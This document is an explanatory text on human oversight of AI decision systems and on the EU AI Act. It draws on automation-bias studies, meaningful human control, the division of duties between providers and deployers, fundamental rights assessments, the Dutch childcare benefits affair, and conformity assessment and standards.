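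A well-timed warning may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, coloured according to the average rating that three other language models gave the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The errors were again inserted deliberately, and other models could probably spot them. Those models may be worse at spotting ChatGPT's own mistakes, because they are likely to make the same ones.

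In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians responded to errors an AI made naturally. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw the AI's answers with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

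The AI clearly helped the physicians. The study's counts also show whether the physicians improved on the AI.

| | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The physicians avoided 31 of the AI's 92 errors, or 34 per cent, but gave a wrong final answer in 10 per cent of the cases where the AI was right. In those cases, their own first answer was usually wrong and they did not switch to the AI's. They made 128 errors in total, compared with 92 if they had accepted every AI answer, the same pattern as in the invented example. These were examination questions, on which language models do well, so the comparison could be different with patients, whom doctors can examine and question.

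Sources made the physicians trust the AI more, whether or not it was right. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, 92 per cent kept their answer if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, compared with 35 per cent (8 out of 23) if they thought a source did. The numbers are small, but the gap is large and fits the earlier finding that explanations can make people accept wrong recommendations.

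Time pressure seems to affect the size of errors caused by AI advice more than their frequency. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, making 560 of their assessments with AI advice. The advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements and abandon 38 right ones. The rate of these harmful changes stayed at about 7 per cent when the experts had to hurry, but their estimates were further from the truth.

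Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight relies on artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, and that researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI at work. Real overseers may do better because more is at stake, or worse because errors are rarer and the work is duller.

People may also want a human involved for reasons other than reducing errors. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents chose between hypothetical hiring procedures. They were 29 percentage points more likely to choose one in which a human decided after the AI's suggestions than one in which the AI decided alone. Human involvement mattered more to them than a right of appeal, an opt-out or a bias audit. An applicant may reasonably want a person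 to consider her case even if that person is no more accurate than the AI. But a recruiter who has two seconds per application cannot give her case that consideration, even if the employer advertises human review.

### Meaningful human control

The distinction between real and nominal control became prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has only nominal control, because he does not decide anything. Article 36, a British campaign group, called in 2013 for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

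The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before anyone had defined it well. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it that apply to civilian as well as military systems. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under *tracing*, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

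The ranking system fails the tracking condition if the employer wants people who can do the job but the software ranks applicants higher for fluent prose. It fails the tracing condition if the vendor's engineers don't know how employers use the scores and the recruiter doesn't know what the scores mean. Both failures can occur even if the recruiter has an override button. A system that runs without anyone watching could satisfy both conditions if its designers understood it well and had built it to respond to the right reasons.

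This account is better than one that only requires human approval of the output, but it is harder to test. It also depends heavily on whose reasons count. If only the employer's reasons counted, software that carried out a prejudiced employer's wishes would be under meaningful human control.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they instructed a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a conference scheduled for November 2026. At the end of 2025 the group still had no agreed text. It works by consensus, so a single military power can block the result. Its drafts referred to "context-appropriate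 human judgement and control", while the United States has long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves more to commanders' discretion. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution there that led to further talks in New York.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

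One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misjudged the situation, and early accounts stressed their error more than the panel's design. Self-driving cars raise the same problem. The Parliament Magazine reports that in the 2018 Uber crash, the car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision.

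A recruiter could end up in the same position. Suppose her employer gives her two hours to review 300 applications, ranked by an algorithm that discriminates against older people. If an applicant complains, the employer may reply that a trained employee made the final decision. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Green's objection to oversight policies is closely related, because the arrangement that exposes the reviewer to blame also makes the algorithm look safe.

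The idea can wrongly excuse overseers who have the time, information and authority they need and still don't look. A fair way to identify them is to ask whether a competent person in the same position would probably have caught the error. Without evidence of how competent people perform in that position, an employer can easily assume that they would have caught it.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

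Evidence that human oversight works has to come from tests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to establish whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. In the second, overseers work with the system for a set period while testers measure how many errors they detect and correct. The checklist is easy to apply, but an employer can tick every box even if its recruiters miss most of the errors. The empirical test measures how well people oversee the system, but it requires research skills, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often it should be repeated.

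Green would go further and require a public agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works and then obtain public approval. The burden of proof belongs with the agency, although a small town council could hardly run its own trial.

The large sample needed is a real obstacle. In the invented example, the reviewer breaks even if she wrongly overturns 2.1 per cent of the right recommendations. A test with 100 right recommendations cannot reliably distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent. Even with 950, an observed rate of 3 per cent would have a margin of error of about one percentage point. A provider already has to test the system itself before sale, and it can also run a reviewer test of that size then, across many customers. A deployer could then make smaller checks to find serious failures, such as a recruiter who never overrides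 anything.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing reviewers who work alone with reviewers who see the AI's prediction, with and without a rationale linked to evidence. It also recommends measuring whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of applicants than for others. People are likely to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so tests should include some errors planted in ordinary work without warning. Airports already do this by adding fake images of weapons to luggage X-rays.

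The draft European standard on human oversight, which the German standards body DIN published in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on testing for automation bias. Other clauses cover how quickly overseers must react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and keeping the two reviewers of a biometric match independent. According to DIN, the public could comment on the draft until 7 October, so the final wording may differ.

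Testing reviewers seems worthwhile wherever a provider or deployer relies on human review to make a risk acceptable. If the reviewers do badly, more time, a clearer screen or different reviewers may help. If none of these helps, the employer should use the ranking system only if its errors would be acceptable without human review.

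## How duties are divided between developers and deployers

Even a careful reviewer controls only part of a decision. When a system for ranking job applicants places a capable woman 140th, the vendor has chosen the training data, another company may have built the underlying language model, and the employer has decided to read only the top 30 applications. Each of them can truthfully tell her that others contributed to the outcome.

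In 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, an employer is accountable to a data protection authority that can question and fine it. Publishing a statement on responsible AI does not make the employer accountable to job applicants, because they have no recourse under the statement if the employer ignores it.

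Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise, and liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. An engineer who hides a flaw deserves blame even if no authority questions him, and a company may have to pay for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of applications built on large language models and found that writers often equate accountability with transparency, explainability or liability. They describe transparency without accountability as "publication without consequence".

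### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The makers and users of a learning system cannot fully foresee or control its behaviour, which depends on what it has learned as well as on what a programmer wrote.
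3. They are therefore not responsible for the harm that this behaviour causes.
4. The machine is not a moral agent either, so nobody is responsible.

The first premise is too strict if it requires people to foresee the particular harm. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but he can foresee that it may bite someone, and he could have kept it on a lead. Similarly, the vendor cannot know that this woman will be ranked 140th, but it can expect a system trained on past hiring decisions to rank some good applicants too low.

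The strength of the second premise depends on the system. A vendor that sells a fixed model can test it on thousands of CVs beforehand and measure its errors, and both the vendor and the employer can stop using it. The premise is stronger for a system that keeps learning from each employer's decisions, or for an agent that plans its own steps. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that companies change models and safety features after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. Still, people choose whether to sell or use an unpredictable system. Matthias recognised this but thought giving up such machines was unrealistic.

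Concluding that nobody is responsible also overlooks shared failings. The vendor may have tested too little, the employer may have ignored the manual, and the recruiter may have rushed. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It seems more common in organisations than a true gap in responsibility, where everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the harm. In a true gap, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with some ordinary accidents, but someone still needs to explain the ranking to the woman and correct it.

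The law can assign tasks such as monitoring and bias testing to a developer or deployer in advance. An authority can then check whether a provider monitored its product without having to prove that the provider foresaw a particular harm. Such duties also produce some of the foresight that Matthias thought was missing, since a vendor that has to test for bias can hardly claim later that it had no way of knowing. They do not make anyone blameworthy for a harm that no test would have found, and they help only if every important task is assigned to someone.

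### What the provider and the deployer owe

The AI Act lists the provider's duties in Article 16 and the deployer's in Article 26. The table gives the main duties except human oversight, with the article numbers in brackets.

| Bearer | Duty | In the hiring example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Run a quality management system (17) | The vendor names the manager who must approve each new version |
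| Provider | Write technical documentation and keep it for ten years (11, 18) | It records which CVs it trained on and the error rates for men and women |
| Provider | Build in automatic logging (12) and keep the logs it controls (19) | The software records its version and every applicant's score |
| Provider | Supply instructions for use (13) | The manual names the types of job for which the vendor has tested the system |
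| Provider | Monitor the system after sale (72) and correct faults (20) | The vendor finds that a new version penalises career breaks, fixes it and tells its customers |
| Deployer | Use the system as instructed (26) | The employer does not use it to choose whom to dismiss |
| Deployer | Ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative (26) | It replaces an outdated job description before the ranking starts |
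| Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (26) | It stores the scores of all 300 applicants |
| Deployer | Inform workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace (26) | It tells the works council and the staff who may apply for internal posts |
| Deployer | Inform the people about whom the system helps to decide (26) | It tells all 300 applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system |
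| Deployer | Monitor the system, and suspend it and raise the alarm if it may present a risk (26) | It notices that older applicants almost always come last, stops using the system, and tells the vendor and the authority |

The division mostly follows what each party can control, since only the vendor can retrain the model and only the employer knows how its recruiters use the scores. Monitoring is harder to divide because the vendor may see the scores but not how well the people hired do their jobs, and each employer sees only its own hires rather than patterns across the vendor's customers. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If those instructions don't include comparing age groups, an employer could follow them and never notice a disparity.

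The logging rules have a similar weakness. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so the vendor decides what the ranking system records. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for someone who wants to challenge a decision. In France, for example, people have five years to bring an employment discrimination claim. The Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which an authority could read as longer than six months for hiring. However, data protection law discourages employers from keeping personal data longer than they need to.

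Deployers do not always realise that they have their own duties. An adviser who prepares deployers for the Act, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception. This is one practitioner's experience, but it fits how many companies buy software, expecting the supplier to have dealt with the law.

The European Union's 2026 amendment reduced the paperwork for smaller providers. Small and medium-sized firms, and those that have recently outgrown that category, may now submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to draw up. The amendment also extended a simpler way of setting up a quality management system from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. The amended Article 17 requires the level of protection to stay the same. That may be difficult to ensure, because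 a firm of twelve people can sell a system for ranking job applicants to employers who have a million applicants between them.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Responsibility can move along the supply chain. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties in any of three situations:

- **It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.** A recruitment agency that sells the vendor's software under its own brand becomes the provider, though the two firms can agree by contract to divide the work differently.
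- **It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.** An employer might retrain the software on its own past hires, in a way that the vendor never planned for and that affects compliance.
- **It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.** An employer might set up a general office chatbot to rank its applicants.

The third situation is likely to surprise people because the employer would need a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software that it did not write. It is also unclear how much use counts as a change of purpose. A standing procedure for ranking every applicant with the chatbot looks like a change, but a recruiter who pastes in three CVs once may not have legally changed the chatbot's purpose.

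The rules are also hard to apply when a high-risk system is used for a different high-risk purpose. If the employer uses the ranking software, unaltered, to select staff for dismissal, the third situation does not apply because the software was already high-risk. The second requires a modification, and the employer has not obviously modified anything. The employer has breached Article 26 by ignoring the instructions, but it may still count as only a deployer.

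When a new provider takes over, the original one is no longer the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new one. The 2026 text specifies that this includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The employer that retrained the ranking software, for example, might learn that the model misreads foreign diplomas and get a test version to check whether retraining has made this worse. The duty does not override trade secret protection.

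The original provider is exempt from all this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The exception is fair to a company that sells a writing assistant and does not want it used for hiring. But an employer that ignores the restriction takes on all of a provider's duties with no right to the information it needs to perform them. In practice the employer should buy a product made for hiring, and the exception gives it a strong reason to do so if it knows about the rule. An exclusion that appears only in the small print may not protect the original provider, because its advertising also counts under the Commission's draft guidelines.

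Article 25 also covers firms that supply parts. If a manufacturer builds another company's high-risk AI alarm into a patient monitor and sells both under its own name, the manufacturer is the alarm's provider. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the supplier will give the provider. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

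### What the maker of a general-purpose model owes

If the vendor builds its ranking system on another company's large language model, the European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model's provider to give the vendor up-to-date documentation. The documentation must enable the vendor to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own obligations. *Annex XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which include a general description of the model, its acceptable-use policy, the formats it accepts and information about its training data.

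The model's provider has to tell the authorities more than it has to tell the vendor. Its documentation for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, must include the results of its evaluations, but Annex XII does not mention them. The vendor could argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without seeing the test results. Even with those results, the vendor still has to test the finished product itself, because the provider's tests may have had nothing to do with hiring.

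A written agreement under Article 25 could fill the gap, for example by requiring the model's provider to announce every update a month ahead. A small vendor is unlikely to get such terms from one of the world's largest technology companies. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but they will be voluntary.

A company that publishes a model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence does not have to give the vendor the Article 53 documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 25 still seems to require a written agreement between the vendor and that company, even if the vendor only downloaded the model from a website. Perhaps the licence counts as the agreement, but standard licences rarely commit the company to helping the vendor.

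Responsibility can also become unclear inside a company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the voluntary EU code asks providers of the most capable models to allocate four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It also asks them to give the people who hold these tasks enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without those resources, they would struggle to do the job, like the recruiter with two hours for 300 applications.

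### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must assess how it could affect people's rights. Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, applies this duty to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A ministry that buys a ranking system for hiring must therefore do the assessment, even though an ordinary private employer using the same system is exempt.

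| What the assessment must describe | What the ministry might write |
| --- | --- |
| The process in which it will use the system | Recruiters read the thirty highest-ranked applications |
| The period and frequency of use | Two years, for about forty vacancies a year |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, including those with foreign diplomas |
| The specific risks of harm to them | The system may misread the diplomas and rank their holders too low |
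| Human oversight | A second recruiter reads twenty random applications from below the top thirty |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | It suspends the ranking, and a named official reviews the rejections |

The ministry may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case or rely on one carried out by the provider. It must update its assessment if the facts change. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale, and enters a summary in the EU database. The ministry does not need the authority's approval, and Article 27 does not expressly forbid it to go ahead if the assessment reveals a serious risk, though equality law and other rules may.

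The private employer will probably have to do a data protection impact assessment instead. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, and ranking hundreds of applicants by their personal characteristics very likely does. This older assessment is stricter in some ways, because the organisation must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate, and consult the data protection authority if a high risk would remain. Article 27 contains none of these steps, but it explicitly covers human oversight and complaint arrangements.

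When a ministry has to do both a data protection impact assessment and a fundamental rights impact assessment, the amended Article 27 lets it refer to the first in the second or copy over the relevant parts. Combining them saves work, but the combined document can still be long. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, is 64 pages long.

The AI Office has drafted a questionnaire that deployers will have to use for fundamental rights impact assessments. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the European Commission invited comments until 15 January 2027 and asked deployers to volunteer to test the draft on their own systems. The duty to carry out these assessments does not apply yet, so nobody can judge their quality.

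The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that none of the providers and deployers it interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical problems and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias. The study drew on 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. It took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before Article 27 applied, so it cannot show whether the article will change what organisations do.

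Data protection assessments are a better guide to what a legal duty achieves, because the GDPR has required them since 2018. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries who carry out, audit or advise on such assessments. Organisations seldom followed an established method and often improvised one to suit their own processes. They rarely considered trade-offs between aims of protection. The professionals also thought the assessments neglected the interests of the people whose data were at stake, which is a serious failing because the assessments are meant to protect those people.

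The interviewees thought it made sense to build the new rights assessments on data protection assessments, or even to cover everything in a single assessment, but they worried about "assessment fatigue". The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, so the study cannot show how common each problem is. The interviewees were probably more conscientious than average, since they agreed to talk for an hour about privacy assessments. A ministry that copies a weak data protection assessment into its rights assessment will carry over the weaknesses, and the amendment has made copying easier.

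### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. It could reclaim a whole year's benefits over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many families fell into debt. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications its officials should check. For several years, until 2018, the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked a flagged application were not told why the model had given it a high score.

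A parliamentary committee published its findings on the affair in December 2020 in *Unprecedented Injustice*. The report criticised almost everyone involved, nearly all of whom could blame someone else. The Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for childcare policy, but the tax authority belonged to the Ministry of Finance. Tax officials could say that the law required full repayment, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted that reading until October 2019. The judges could say that Parliament had written the law. Members of Parliament had called for tougher action against fraud, but could complain that ministers had not told them how harshly the rules worked.

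Several forums, in Bovens's sense, existed, but for years none of them did its job. Parliament lacked information, and the court deferred to the authority it was supposed to check. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text, so they could not explain to a judge what had gone wrong. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, long after many families had lost their savings or homes, and he also led the next government.

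Under the AI Act, the tax authority would have been both provider and deployer because it ran its own model, so it could not have blamed a vendor. It would have had to document the model's inputs, keep logs, and identify the groups at risk before first use, and an honest assessment would have had to mention foreign nationals. But the model only selected people for checks. Officials and judges applied the rule on full repayment, including to Dutch nationals. An assessment of the AI system could easily have led the authority to remove nationality from the model but keep the repayment rule, which caused most of the harm.

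## How developers show that they comply

If the AI Act had applied to the Dutch tax authority's model, the authority would have had to assess the model before using it, but would not have needed an outside body to approve the assessment. For most uses in Annex III, including public benefits and hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

### The hiring vendor's path to market

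Suppose the vendor launches a new ranking system in early 2028, when the high-risk rules for hiring already apply. The vendor has set up its quality management system, written its technical documentation and tested the ranking system. It then takes four steps.

1. **Internal control.** The vendor checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and that the technical documentation shows a system that meets the requirements. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.
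2. **Declaration of conformity.** A manager signs a statement that the system complies with the Act and, because it processes personal data, with data protection law. The vendor thereby takes responsibility for compliance. It must keep the declaration for ten years.
3. **CE marking.** The vendor adds the letters "CE", which also appear on toys and kettles. Software can carry the mark digitally, for example on its login screen.
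4. **Registration.** The vendor enters itself and the system in a public EU database, with the intended purpose, a short description of the data and logic, and the instructions for use.

The CE mark on the ranking system is therefore the vendor's own claim. An authority can later demand the documentation and may disagree with it, but an employer who sees the mark should not assume that anyone other than the vendor has looked at the product.

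A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A vendor whose software learns from each employer's decisions therefore has good reason to describe in advance what may change and within what limits. The Act does not specify how precise this plan must be. A vendor could write that the system "will adapt to improve performance", which would cover almost anything, and an authority would have to decide whether to accept it.

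### When a provider needs an outside assessor

A *notified body* is an independent organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments. Whether a provider needs one depends mainly on what the AI system is used for.

| System | Who assesses it |
| --- | --- |
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and asylum | The provider |
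| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

If a biometric system for police, migration or asylum authorities needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body.

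In its 2026 amendment, the European Union added a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. The only Annex III systems on the list are those for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, which confirms how narrow outside assessment is. Legislators originally limited it partly because product certifiers had little experience with this kind of risk. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses without a new law, but has not done so.

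The arrival of standards will reduce independent checking of biometric systems. A company selling face recognition must use a notified body, an independent assessor, until standards cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. After that, a company that applies the standards can choose to assess its own system. A similar condition applies to a manufacturer that is allowed by product law to skip the outside assessor. It may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the same AI Act requirements. A toy maker whose product has an AI safety component would not currently meet that condition.

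Outside assessors may be lenient when the company they assess chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), using industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. The researchers had some auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and rechecked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories reduced their pollution. Factories and software differ, but a notified body has the same incentive to be lenient when the provider it assesses chooses and pays it.

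The amendment partly removes this incentive for one group of systems. The EU's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, although the provider still pays. Requiring notified bodies to assess hiring software would add more protection if an authority assigned them in the same way.

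### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are meant to make thresholds such as "appropriate" accuracy more precise. European standards bodies have supplied this kind of technical detail for EU product laws since 1985.

Once these bodies have written a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows a cited standard has a *presumption of conformity*, so an authority that disagrees has to show why the system still breaks the law. The presumption extends only to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", according to the Commission's request for the AI standards. Using a standard is voluntary, but a vendor that doesn't use one has to justify its own method.

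In May 2023 the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards by 30 April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is drafting the standards but missed the deadline. In February 2025 the Commission had about a dozen officials review all the drafts. It told the European Ombudsman a year later that they had found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure so that a draft could skip the final vote if it did well in the public consultation.

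In October 2026 the Commission cited EN 18286, on quality management. The others do not appear to have been cited by early December.

| Standard | Subject | Related article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13, 14 |
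| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |

The letters "pr" mark a draft. The committee still has to deal with the public's comments on the oversight draft.

The order in which the standards arrive matters to the vendor. By following EN 18286, it can gain the presumption that it has a proper quality management system, including procedures for testing and handling data. Following the standard does not show that the ranking is accurate or that it treats older applicants acceptably. The drafts on bias and accuracy cover those questions, and the vendor has until December 2027 to prepare for them.

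If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write *common specifications*, which create the same presumption. In February 2026, it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and preferred to fill gaps with guidance. Guidance is quicker to produce but creates no presumption. Because the new application dates are fixed, a vendor could have to comply in December 2027 with some requirements that no standard or common specification covers.

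### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems. The certificate does not give them a presumption of conformity with the Act, because the Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal.

The Commission also had substantive reasons. It assessed whether the standard could cover Article 17 and found "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'" and in the purpose of the management system. ISO management standards define risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, many of which the organisation sets itself. The AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A vendor using such a standard could therefore treat unfair rankings mainly as a threat to its reputation, and consider the risk small because rejected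 applicants seldom find out.

The certificate also covers how an organisation manages AI, whereas the Act requires each high-risk system to meet its requirements, so a certified vendor can still sell a system that does not meet them. Document control, staff responsibilities and internal audits are useful for both the certificate and the Act. The vendor would have to add the Act's requirements to its existing management system and check the result against EN 18286.

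### Can a conformity procedure protect fundamental rights?

Critics doubt that methods designed for kettles and lifts can protect people from discrimination. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. A conformity assessment compares a product with a specification, so it needs a specification that someone can test.
2. Whether a system violates a right depends on the context and often on balancing one interest against another.
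3. A standard must therefore either leave that question open, for example by requiring only a procedure, or settle it in advance with a fixed threshold.
4. If it leaves the question open, a system can conform and still violate rights.
5. If it settles the question, private standards bodies are making a decision about rights for which they have neither the expertise nor the democratic authority.

The Commission's checklist supports the first step. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product and not the competence of the company or person using it. These criteria suit the strength of a lift cable but are hard to apply to human oversight, which depends heavily on the overseer's competence.

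Under the case law on indirect discrimination, the same gap between men and women in a ranking might be lawful for an employer that needs a scarce qualification and unlawful for one that could use a fairer test. The vendor sells the same software to both but assesses it only once.

Galvagna's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that EU policymakers seem to rely on standards for detailed guidance on protecting rights, but the bodies that write the standards appear to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret those rights. The European Ombudsman's office agreed in 2025 that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices", according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. The European Commission (2025) conceded only that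 including rights in a product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

Complying with the AI Act does not replace other legal duties. The presumption of conformity covers only the Act's requirements, so a rejected job applicant can still sue for discrimination, and a judge can find that a system with a CE mark discriminated. Standards therefore do not overrule the courts. This protection is weaker in practice, because few applicants sue, and an employer will probably present the mark as evidence that it took care.

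Defenders can also reject the choice in the third step. A standard can require the vendor to measure error rates for men and women, report them in a set format and test whether the software reads CVs written with assistive technology. These requirements are testable and matter for rights, but they leave a regulator or judge to decide, with better evidence, how large a gap between the error rates the law permits.

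The Commission also points to political control. It checks each standard before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object afterwards. This control works better for spotting a missing requirement than a questionable value judgement inside a statistical method.

The argument is a good reason not to treat a CE mark as proof that a system respects rights. It does not show that conformity assessment is useless for protecting them, since a vendor that has measured nothing is unlikely to notice a violation. Standards should specify what to measure, and legislators, regulators or courts should set any limits that depend on balancing competing interests. A numerical limit on disparities would be better set in common specifications than in a private standard, because the Commission is at least publicly answerable for common specifications.

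### Who writes the standards

If standards involve choices about rights, it matters who makes those choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent, while 9 per cent represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies.

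The Commission disputes that industry dominates, citing a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts are hard to reconcile, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. The Commission admits it has no official statistics. The committee's membership list does not show professional affiliations, and its code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another, so outsiders cannot properly check either count.

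Industry has a legitimate place on the committee because its engineers know how systems fail and will have to apply the standards. Consumer groups, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses also have EU-funded representatives there. A small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. But attending meetings for years is expensive, and large companies can afford to send several people.

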